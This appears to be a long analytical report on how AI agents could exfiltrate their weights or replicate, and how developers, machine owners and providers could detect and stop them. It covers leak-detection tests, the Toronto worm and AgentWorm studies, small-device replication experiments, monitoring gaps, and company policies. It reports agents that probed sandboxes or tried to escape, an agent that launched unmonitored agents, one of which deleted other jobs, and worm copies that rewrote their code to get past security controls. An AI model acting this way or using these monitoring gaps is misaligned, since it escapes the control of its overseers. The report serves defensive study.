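Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the test reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5, the largest value the method allows in that case. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If one honest answer in ten is suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic doesn't tend to raise the score, but a leak that makes suspicious answers more common does.

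The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching that score, no matter how long the test runs. Allowing for possible errors in q raises this limit to 1%. The full test averages seven scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious.

In experiments on four models, this test never raised a false alarm. It caught the simpler leak every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. On two models it also reliably caught the stealthier leak at higher rates of leakage, but on the other two it almost never caught it within 250 answers.

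On one of those two models, the test missed leaks of up to 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, leaking 1 TB would require about 260 trillion tokens. If a token is roughly 4 bytes of text, a service sending 1,000 GB a day would need nearly three years to produce that many. The test is therefore much better at protecting a large model than a password or an encryption key, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. It also needs recalibration if the model, the serving software or the mix of prompts changes.

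Both papers tested models with at most about 32 billion parameters, but Anthropic, where Warr works, has begun to use the idea on its own service. In October 2026 it reported a prototype that checks whether answers on its production systems come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company also began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic so that it can detect changes in transit. By the time of the report, it had found one rare, harmless fault this way. Anthropic hasn't reported how much data an intruder could still get past the prototype.

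### Noticing a transfer in time

A cap on outgoing data only delays the transfer, so something else has to detect it. The most direct sign is an increase in volume, which is easier to see when the cap is low. Since large transfers are normal on a research cluster but not on a server that sends out short answers, a developer needs a separate baseline for each type of machine.

An unfamiliar destination can be a clearer sign. If the network blocks outgoing connections by default, a program's attempt to reach an unknown server fails and can trigger an alert before any data leaves. Some copies don't pass through the equipment that enforces these rules, so Anthropic also prevents cloud systems from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

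Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are fake systems or files meant to attract intruders. A developer could, for instance, create a file that looks like model weights but that no employee or program needs, and set an alarm for when it is opened. Anyone who opens it is probably exploring without permission, so false alarms should be rare. The alarm could also catch an agent that is searching widely for something else, which the developer would want to know about anyway.

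Monitoring what agents do can give an earlier warning than monitoring the network. In August 2026 Anthropic described a classifier that monitors some of the company's test environments for agents that aggressively probe their surroundings, try to escape or unexpectedly gain internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's broader monitoring of its internal agents is less complete. For most employees in February, a language model reviewed at least 10% of the code edits and commands by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The reviewing model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one test. In real use, it flagged about 10,000 items a week, but after automatic filtering, a researcher read only about 20 transcripts a week and some summaries. By August the monitoring covered more kinds of traffic, but according to rud.is, it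 sampled some of them at 0.2% or less.

The same summary describes an agent that was working on a very sensitive cluster and started other, unmonitored agents. One of them deleted many other jobs, and Anthropic discovered these agents only because of the deletions. A similar agent that copied weights might have gone unnoticed, because copying doesn't delete anything. Network monitoring is a useful backup because it can detect a large transfer even if nobody has a record of the agent that started it.

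Detection usually takes much longer than the response. In April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a data collection platform to access several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never had access to the weights, but the case suggests that a developer will gain more from detecting intrusions sooner than from speeding up a response that already takes only an hour or two.

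On a fast connection, even 90 minutes is too long. At 10 Gbit/s, 1 TB leaves in 13 minutes, so only an automatic cut-off could stop it. But a false alarm may interrupt a service with millions of users or a training run on thousands of GPUs. After a few such interruptions, staff will be tempted to raise the threshold or add an exception. It therefore makes sense to cut connections automatically only for signs that are rarely false, such as someone opening a decoy file. For an ambiguous increase in traffic, the system could slow the connection until someone has looked at it, for example to 1 Mbit/s, which would give that person days to decide.

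A very slow transfer can outlast the logs of how it began. Sending 1 TB at 1 Mbit/s takes 93 days, and many companies delete their logs after 90. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days because some intruders have stayed hidden for nearly 400.

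## When the weights are public or only the scaffolding moves

The controls described so far protect weights that only the developer has. They make no difference to an agent that is built on an open-weight model or copies only its scaffolding.

Other people can still block these copies. A full copy of an open-weight agent needs a machine to run on, so whether it runs depends largely on the owners of the machines it might reach. A copy without weights needs a company to run the model for it, and that company can refuse.

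### The Toronto worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Earlier worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, carried a fixed list of software flaws to exploit, so patching those flaws could stop them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. The team, led from the University of Toronto, withheld many operational details.

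The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU. The researchers used the model without further training. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and left it to run for seven days.

In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies on 20.4 of them, about 62% of the 33-machine network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Once the worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there about 88% of the time, so it failed more often at breaking in than at copying itself. The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure is probably the share of the 31.3 identified vulnerabilities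 that the worm exploited.

Only some of the machines had GPUs. When the worm took over one of these, it set up a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on weaker machines had only the scaffolding and sent their requests to the GPU machines. If one GPU machine was overloaded or went offline, the requests went to another. A single machine with a good GPU could therefore support copies of the worm on devices that couldn't run the model themselves.

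The 62% is hard to compare with Palisade Research's results, such as Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate. Palisade required a working model on the target machine, while the Toronto team counted any independent copy of the agent, wherever its model was running.

Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, because surviving copies keep running and can reinfect cleaned machines. That holds only while the copies can reach a GPU machine. A company with only a few GPU machines could disconnect them all and block connections to any outside its network, which would leave the remaining copies without a model. At the start of each run, the worm's model was on machines outside the test network, which represented earlier victims, so a rule against unapproved outgoing connections might have stopped the worm before it made any copies.

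The network was an easy target because every machine had at least one planted vulnerability and none had security software or an active defence. But the researchers also limited the worm, since they gave it no way to hide and did not try to make its traffic less noticeable. The experiment is strong evidence that a freely available model can sustain a worm if there are enough vulnerable machines, but much weaker evidence about how the worm would fare on a monitored network.

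### Anthropic's small-device study

The Toronto worm needed at least one machine with a data-centre GPU. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which Anthropic published on 12 October, suggests that small models may be only months away from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

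They tested parts of the process separately. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get inference running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Qwen3.5-9B was installing a different model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. So the experiment tested setup on unfamiliar machines, the stage at which several of the stronger agents in the Palisade test had failed, though with a much larger model.

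Another experiment tested whether very cheap hardware could run a useful model. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory apiece (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent that needed to write 100,000 tokens to set up one copy would take about three days. This fits the researchers' expectation that the number of infected devices would double over days, not minutes.

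Even a large number of such devices would have modest computing power. 量子位 reports an estimate based on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, they could run about 133,000 copies of the model and produce 80,000 tokens per second, roughly as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second per copy, the total would be only about 52,000. One small data centre has more capacity than that network, but nobody can switch off all two million devices at once.

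The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed the copying. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

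The researchers simplified two important steps. Each device had an open port that required no login, so the agent didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because the devices were too small for it. 量子位 reports that the model GLM-5.2 installed on them had only 8 billion parameters, so it was spreading a much weaker model than itself.

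Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected to the method and the headline. He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the AI programs and that the programs had instructions to spread. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes. He is right that the study doesn't demonstrate self-replication on household devices. But Zhou and Freeman didn't claim that this had already happened, and the experiments show which parts of the process are no longer much of an obstacle.

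Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after that, though they call the date a rough estimate. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have done so only in a test with unlocked devices. A model with 30 billion parameters would also need about 15 GB even at 4 bits per parameter, so it would have to run in pieces across several TV boxes, as Gemma did, or find better hardware.

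One result suggests that copies could improve without any change to their weights. In the first generation, small models managed the setup task 45% of the time. Later generations could read notes left by earlier copies, and Nolan reports that the best of them managed it 84% of the time. These notes are part of the scaffolding and take up almost no space.

No published test appears to have confirmed the forecast by early December. The response has mostly been commentary. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), for example, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". Computer worms have indeed spread across insecure devices for years. Unlike these worms, an agent might work out how to use a device that its author had not prepared for.

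### What the owners of receiving machines can do

Most of the useful defences are ordinary security measures. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that patching, network segmentation, isolating infected machines and revoking stolen credentials still block the routes the Toronto worm uses to spread. An agent can't put weights on a machine it can't get into, however easily it obtained them. The Toronto experiments ran without active defences, though, so they don't show how much each measure would slow the worm.

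**Patching** removes known software flaws. One flaw in the Toronto network, the one WannaCry exploited, has had a patch since 2017. But the Toronto worm also used published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. An owner who takes weeks to install updates may be too late. Patching also doesn't correct weak passwords or badly configured services, and the researchers had planted such mistakes in the network too.

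**Closed ports** keep a machine from accepting connections it doesn't need. Closing ports or requiring a login would have removed the easy way into Anthropic's emulated devices. But the owner of a cheap TV box may not know it has an open port, and the manufacturer may no longer supply updates. Often the only practical choices are to replace the device or put it on a separate network where it can't reach anything important.

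**Network segmentation** divides a network so that a machine in one part can't freely connect to machines in another. It seems especially useful against a worm like Toronto's, because it can separate the few machines that can run a model from the many that can't. A copy on an office printer is much less dangerous if it can't reach a GPU server. However, people who use the GPU servers still need an approved route to them, and an agent may gain access to that route by taking over one of their computers.

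If an owner cleans one machine while others on the network are still infected, those machines may reinfect it using the same flaw or a stolen password. The Toronto copies shared the credentials they found, so a password stolen from one machine could give access to others. It's safer to isolate the affected part of the network first, then replace its passwords and patch its machines before reconnecting them.

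An owner can also watch for likely signs that a copy has arrived, such as a large incoming file, a new inference server, or a GPU that is busy when nobody should be using it. Air and colleagues at Palisade doubted that owners could rely on these signs, because the copying followed no single pattern, looked routine in organisations that work with AI, and took no more than an hour.

The two newer studies show further difficulties. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter, about as much as a film, and a TV box can run part of a model without a GPU. The Toronto worm's copies on weaker machines wouldn't have triggered any of the three alerts, because those machines received no weights and ran no model. A more telling sign would be repeated requests from a workstation or smart device to a GPU server it had never contacted before.

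An alert is therefore more useful on some machines than on others. An unexplained inference server is almost certainly a problem on a hospital's file server, but on a research cluster it's probably someone's experiment. The cluster's owner can require people to register each inference server they start, so that unregistered ones stand out. Otherwise the security team has to judge every new inference server by its behaviour.

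Alerts should also come from somewhere the agent can't change. Several times, the Toronto worm altered its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get past security controls on the machine it was using. Guan and colleagues expected that an agent could interfere with any protection on a machine it controlled, so they enforced their experiment's limits from outside the virtual machines. For the same reason, network monitoring is preferable to security software that runs only on the receiving machine.

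Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thought Palisade's results might look far less scary in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. That is plausible for a well-run company network, but home devices usually have no monitoring at all. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, people would have to clean about a fifth of them every day to keep the number steady, and most owners wouldn't know theirs was infected.

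### Copies that leave the weights behind

An API-only replica does not need a machine that can run the model. It calls a model on a provider's servers, so almost any computer with an internet connection is powerful enough.

In 2026 this possibility led to an argument about "personality self-replicators", where the personality is the text that gives an agent its goals, manner and memories. An agent such as OpenClaw is largely this text plus a public program, so it could spread by copying a few files long before any model could steal its own weights. The copies would probably do less damage than a powerful model outside anyone's control, but they could still be a nuisance to remove, like a computer virus.

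The argument also has an evolutionary part. Agents can edit their own instructions and memory, so copies may gradually diverge. If a change makes a copy better at spreading or avoiding removal, copies with that change will become more common, even if nobody planned it and no agent understands why. The notes in Anthropic's study are a small example of how text passed between copies can make later ones more capable.

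The low technical barrier is the strongest part of this argument. An agent that already manages a server and has a working API key for a model may need only a few ordinary steps to start another copy. The evolutionary part is more speculative, because it requires many generations to survive while providers and owners try to remove them. Each copy also costs money to run, so someone may notice the charges.

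Spreading can take even less if there are other agents to take over. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates a worm that passes from one OpenClaw agent to the next by changing how the receiving agent behaves. Across five underlying models, 63% of the attacks succeeded, and the worm kept spreading from agent to agent. It needed neither weights nor a new machine, because each infected agent already had a computer and a provider account, both paid for by its owner.

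The dependence on a model is the main difference between these copies and full ones:

| | Full copy | API-only replica | Toronto worm on a weak machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | Weights and scaffolding | Scaffolding | Scaffolding |
| Where the model runs | On the new machine or machines | At a provider | On another hijacked machine |
| Running cost | Electricity and perhaps rent | A charge for every request | Paid by the machines' owners |
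| Who can cut it off | The machine's owner or host | The provider, the key's owner, the machine's owner or host | The owner of either machine |
| Effect of a provider's refusal | None | The copy stops unless it finds another model | None |

A provider can stop thousands of API-only replicas at once, wherever their machines are, but someone has to find and disable each full copy individually. A full copy also keeps the model it arrived with, while a provider can change the safeguards on a hosted model or withdraw the model.

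The right-hand column is the awkward case. A copy on one of the Toronto network's weaker machines depended on a remote model, as an API-only replica does, but that model ran on another victim's machine. No company was therefore in a position to refuse service. Guan and colleagues stress that refusals and rate limits by commercial AI platforms are irrelevant to a worm like theirs. An API-only replica could also stop depending on a commercial provider if it found a server running an open-weight model, though it would probably be less capable than before.

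### Keys, spending caps and identity checks

An API-only replica needs a key, the secret a provider uses to identify which account to charge. The original agent's key is the easiest to use, so the key's owner has the first chance to stop the copy from working. A key can be limited to one model, one project or one network address. The address limit is the most relevant here because it makes a copied key useless on a machine elsewhere, but it doesn't help if the agent still controls the original machine and can relay the copy's requests through it.

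The owner also has to be able to revoke an agent's key without stopping everything else, which is another reason to give each agent its own. Separate keys also make extra traffic easier to notice. If an agent that usually makes 200 requests a day suddenly makes 2,000, either its behavior has changed or copies of it are using the same key.

A spending cap on an account limits the total spending of all the copies that use it, so adding copies only uses up the money sooner. If an agent costs $2 an hour to run and the account has a cap of $300 a month, the account can pay for 150 hours, which is about six days for one copy or 15 hours for ten. The cap has to stop spending automatically, because an email warning does nothing until someone reads it.

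The cap is weaker if copies can open or steal further accounts. Whether they spread then depends on a simple product:

new accounts per copy = accounts obtained per day × days until the provider closes the account

If each copy needs its own account, obtains a new one every ten days and loses its own after five, it produces an average of 0.5 new copies before it is shut down. Each generation is then half as large as the one before, and 100 copies would lead to only about 100 more before they died out. If the provider takes 20 days to close an account, each copy produces an average of two new ones, and the number of copies doubles with each generation. The provider can therefore stop the spread without catching every replica at once, as long as it closes accounts faster than the copies can replace them.

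Model providers are well placed to detect replicas because the scaffolding sends them the agent's instructions and memory in its prompts. If several accounts send the same unusual instructions and refer to the same past events, they may belong to copies of one agent. The owner of a single machine can't make this comparison and would probably see only encrypted traffic to a well-known AI company.

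Similar prompts aren't proof of replication, though. Thousands of people use the same public scaffolding, and a company may run hundreds of identical agents. A provider that closed every account with matching instructions would cut off many legitimate customers. It would do better to look for a combination of signs, such as matching memories on accounts with different owners, or an agent writing about how to keep its copies running. Some customers also have agreements that limit what the provider may store or read, so the provider has less to compare.

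Each provider sees only the activity on its own service. If one company closes a replica's account, the same scaffolding may work with a competitor's model after small changes. Providers could share information about confirmed replicas, as they might about stolen keys, but they would have to keep their customers' prompts private. Small companies that host open-weight models may lack the staff to investigate and may have little reason to turn away a paying customer.

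A replica also needs somewhere to run its scaffolding. If it rents a server, the hosting company can ask for proof of identity before accepting payment. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that leading models consistently did well at tasks such as navigating cloud providers' websites, so an ordinary sign-up form is not much of a barrier. The institute counted identity checks among the obstacles at the time, but its results are too old to show how current agents would fare.

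Hosts have good reason to check the identity of customers who rent eight GPUs, and those customers will usually accept it. An API-only replica can run on the cheapest server a host offers, where the check might cost more than the first month's rent. Hosts could still limit how many servers a new customer may start before passing a stricter check, which would slow a replica without affecting most customers. Identity checks don't apply to hijacked machines, or to a copy that starts on its owner's computer.

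The *AgentWorm* attacks would pass most of these tests because each affected agent has a valid key and a real customer, and runs on that customer's machine. The provider has to notice that the agent's behaviour has changed, and the owner has to prevent the change. The weaknesses that *AgentWorm* identifies include marketplaces for unaudited extensions and agents that act on whatever is in their memory. An owner can reduce both risks by installing few extensions and requiring approval before an agent changes its permanent instructions.

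### Why small files resist the protections for weights

The methods developers use to protect weights work badly for scaffolding, and RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights helps explain why. Algorithmic insights are the ideas and methods that let a company train better models or train them more cheaply. Like scaffolding, they take up very little space, and many people need them for their daily work.

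The first difficulty is that scaffolding files are smaller than many email attachments. Egress limits barely delay them, and monitoring for large transfers won't detect them. A cap low enough to delay them significantly would also block nearly all other communication.

The second difficulty is the number of copies. A company can keep its weights in a few places because most of its staff only need the model's output. But researchers need to read and discuss an insight to use it, so it ends up in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Scaffolding spreads in a similar way. Programmers copy and edit it, backups include it, and the agent has to read its own instructions to follow them. Much of the program is already public.

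Encryption has the same limitation, because anyone who uses a file needs a readable version of it. A developer can confine readable weights to special hardware, but can't do the same for an idea that a researcher has to understand. An agent's instructions could stay on a server that the agent can't access, but the model still has to receive them as text and may be able to repeat most of them.

Two-party authorization would also be burdensome. A company can require a second person's approval to read the weights because people rarely need to read them. Requiring it for every file that explains how a training method works would slow research severely. An agent may read its instructions and memory thousands of times a day, so requiring approval for each read would also be impractical.

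The comparison isn't perfect, because an insight is valuable only while competitors don't know it. Most scaffolding isn't secret, and an agent could often write a usable replacement if it lost the original. An owner therefore gains little from hiding the agent's instructions, and more from keeping keys and passwords out of the files that would be copied with them. If an agent copies a memory file that contains a working key, the new machine has nearly everything it needs to run the agent. Otherwise, the copy is a few pages of text and a public program, which can't do anything until it gets access to a model.

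## Checking whether the controls would hold

A company can restrict access to its weights, encrypt them and cap outgoing data, and still lose the weights because one control was switched off or didn't cover a forgotten server. A list of controls is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe. An assessor, such as a regulator, an auditor or the company's own security team, needs evidence that would be different if the weights could get out.

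### What an assessor needs

A claim that the controls would hold should first specify the attacker. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay from 2025, asks developers to state which attackers they plan to withstand and which they don't, and to share their record of security incidents. For the transfer step, the statement should also cover the company's own agents, including the permissions an agent starts with, how long it may keep trying, and whether other agents can help it.

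The assessor then needs a list of every copy of the weights, including old checkpoints, compressed versions, backups and copies at cloud providers. For each copy, the list should show which people and systems can read it and every connection through which it could leave. The company should build the list by searching its storage for large files, because documents describe where copies should be, which may not be where they are. Such a search should find copies like the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July 2026.

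Each control also needs evidence that it is running, because a control can fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons, which block dangerous requests, did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who rate the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access without the classifiers. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so the logs contained no sign of trouble. An assessor of weight security should ask for recent examples of a control blocking something, since an empty log could mean that there was nothing to block or that the control was off.

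Penetration tests, in which the company authorizes people to attack its systems, can find weaknesses that no document mentions. The security plans Anthropic published in 2024 included simulated attacks by insiders and through compromised software suppliers (Anthropic, 2026). IFP, a US think tank, published a proposal for government teams to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, sometimes starting with an employee's credentials. A company could run a similar test by giving an agent the same permissions as a real internal agent and asking it to find a dummy weights file. If the testers fail, the assessor should know how long they had and what was off limits, because a short or restricted test may miss weaknesses.

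Drills measure how long the company takes to notice a transfer and stop it. The security team that responds shouldn't know the date, and the company should use dummy data of a realistic size. A few successful drills are weaker evidence than they look. If the team catches all of *n* drills, the highest miss rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

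If the controls hold in all ten drills, the 95% upper confidence bound on their failure rate is still 26%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 drills without a failure. The calculation assumes that real attempts resemble the drills, but an intruder will try to do something the drills didn't cover.

The last piece of evidence is a record of exemptions. Almost every company exempts some people, machines or connections from its rules, and an exemption often lasts longer than the reason for it. The record should give each exemption an owner, a reason and an expiry date.

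### A hypothetical assessment

Suppose a company claims that an agent with a researcher's permissions couldn't get a 1 TB model out of its network before the security team stopped it. The network has a cap of 40 Mbit/s on outgoing data, so the whole transfer would take about 56 hours. In ten surprise drills, the team stopped the transfer within five hours each time. By then, the most that could have left is:

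data lost = 40 million bits per second × 18,000 seconds ÷ 8 = 90 GB

That is 9% of the model, so the claim appears to hold for this model. But the assessor sees in the list of copies that the company also keeps a 54 GB model on the same servers, and an agent could take all of it before the team reacted. The company can make the claim only for the larger model unless it lowers the cap or responds faster.

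The record of exceptions then shows a nightly backup to a second cloud provider. The backup connection is exempt from the cap and runs at 10 Gbit/s, fast enough to send 1 TB in 13 minutes. The company says that only the backup program can use the connection. But it has no record of which accounts can change that program, and none of its drills or penetration tests covered the connection.

The claim fails because the company has no evidence that an agent couldn't use the backup connection. The company made the claim, so the assessor doesn't have to prove that an agent could use it. The ten drills don't support the claim either, because they tested a different route.

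The company could repair the claim by closing the connection, or by testing whether an agent with a researcher's permissions can reach it. The company could also encrypt the backups and show that the agent can't get the key. The weights might still leave, so the claim would have to say only that no usable copy could leave.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic comes closest to naming the attackers its controls are meant to stop. By rud.is' account of the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic's ASL-3 protections should stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that exploit several software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer can currently withstand these attackers. It also expects the problem to get harder as it adds data centres with uneven security, and as theft becomes more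 attractive because there are fewer legitimate ways to copy a model's abilities.

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections. It also makes separate, more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, for instance, it recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 and protection against malicious insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard if other developers don't, and argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a better argument against pausing than against improving security, because a company that secures its weights protects them whatever its rivals do.

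The timing is also tight. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic said its systems could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027, but it aims to broadly harden its internal systems by 1 July 2027. It expected to have met most of its goals by the time such systems arrive, though it did not make them hard commitments. In October it also added goals for the physical security of data centres, which matters more now that it is building its own.

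OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists measures but names no attackers that they should stop.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | Cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | None |
| Access to weights | Two-party approval, hardware keys | Multi-party approval, multi-factor login |
| Outgoing data | Egress limits | Models run in sandboxes with restricted egress by default |
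| Encryption | Not among the ten controls listed in August | In storage and in transit |
| Checks | Regular risk reports, outside review in some cases | Red teaming, penetration tests, general security audits |

Anthropic's ten controls don't include encryption, but it may still encrypt its stored weights. OpenAI doesn't mention encrypting weights while they are in use. OpenAI's general audits, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, examine how a company manages security, but they can't establish that a particular file can't be copied off its systems. The sandboxes in OpenAI's framework also failed within about two months, in the July incident.

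Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking triggers security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company hadn't yet specified its response to the higher "Critical" level. In August 2026, after the July incidents, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

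Google DeepMind ties its security plans to RAND's levels, which makes them easier to compare with an attacker's capabilities. IFP reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop organised crime groups or insiders. IFP's account may be out of date, because Google DeepMind has since revised its framework.

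### Replication is no longer a trigger

Air and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat autonomous replication as a trigger for safeguards, and the latest published policies confirm this. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy is for replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research.

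In October 2024, Anthropic reduced its replication threshold to a checkpoint, which would only prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. It explained that it had originally chosen replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication, at the level of ability it first considered, didn't call for ASL-3 protections.

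OpenAI's reason was different. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company moved replication to its research categories, which cover risks that are poorly understood or lack good tests. That was reasonable in April 2025, but the lack of tests is a weaker reason now that several teams have published them. OpenAI's governance framework doesn't use the word "replication", but its highest tier for loss of control includes something close to it, a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

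The change has had little direct effect on weight security at Anthropic, because Anthropic has applied ASL-3 protections since May 2025 for other reasons. Anthropic still considered self-exfiltration as a way a model could cause harm in its February 2026 risk report. But if its next model were far better at copying itself and no better at anything else, the policy wouldn't by itself require stronger controls. An assessor should therefore ask for replication test results directly.

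### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose security part treats self-exfiltration as a form of insider threat, alongside theft by employees. The code also asks companies to define the attackers they intend to withstand, and to report a serious breach such as self-exfiltration within five days of learning about it.

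The section on insider threats in OpenAI's governance framework defines personnel as employees and contractors, and it mentions models only in the line about sandboxes and restricted egress. The framework is the public summary of what OpenAI does under the code, so the full version may list attackers that the summary leaves out.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders, but it lets them choose the measures. Its duty to report incidents is narrower than the EU code's, because it covers exfiltration of weights only if it causes death or injury.

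New York also requires safety frameworks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for further legislation would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt (Anthropic, 2026). This is a better rule for weights, since the harm may come months after the theft and be hard to trace to it.

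None of these rules specifies a rate for outgoing data or a maximum time to detect a transfer. The draft SL5 standard is more specific, with 43 controls, but it is voluntary. The SL5 Task Force is working towards 2028 or 2029. In May 2025, it had around 40 people from across the industry, and Thiergart thought that much of the infrastructure had to be ready in one to two years and that the work had started about three years late.

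The task force wants only to make SL5 an option, because few companies would accept the full cost today. IFP argues that companies won't pay for it on their own, since each bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind if its rivals spend less. It proposes that the US government fund the missing technology over two to three years. Small pilot sites would run finished models but not train them from scratch, and a full-scale facility costing tens of billions of dollars would follow. Until such sites exist, an assessor can use SL5 to see what is missing but shouldn't expect any company to meet it.

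### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud copies

In November 2025 a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking its own security policy. At the time, the policy promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Anthropic runs Claude in many Amazon and Google data centres, and it had just announced that Microsoft would host the model too. The critic reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers. A competent team with that access could probably extract the weights.

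The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. The critic objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker without making an exception for its own hosts.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He couldn't discuss particular partnerships. A second Anthropic employee at first said the scenario was outside the policy, which since May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders", people who can get access to systems that process weights.

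The critic answered that few readers would take "insiders" to include another company's staff. The second employee disagreed, but clarified that he associated the exclusion with people authorised to access the weights. He thought the policy still covered attacks by cloud staff who could touch the servers but lacked that authorisation. He believed Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said he didn't know all the details and that the judgement wasn't his to make.

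This clarification removed the easiest defence. If cloud staff are covered, Anthropic's compliance depends on whether the hosts' controls would hold against them. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data. The participant added that an outside security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps. This is good evidence that the controls would stop a lone technician, but weaker evidence that they would stop a team with an executive's support and time alone with the hardware, especially since *TEE.fail* had shown a month earlier that physical access could defeat some of the chips' protections.

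Neither side produced a test of the servers that run Claude, so the critic didn't establish a violation and Anthropic didn't publicly rule one out. The dispute showed that the policy's wording was too unclear for an outsider to check. The current policy is harder to violate because Anthropic now prefers general arguments about safety to fixed lists of controls. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers but can't assure a specific level of effectiveness. It still aims to stop corporate spies, so the question about its hosts remains open.

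### What outside reviewers have found

Outside reviewers have seen more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has, and they have been less satisfied with it than the company has. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Around the same time, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. According to rud.is, the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some by August.

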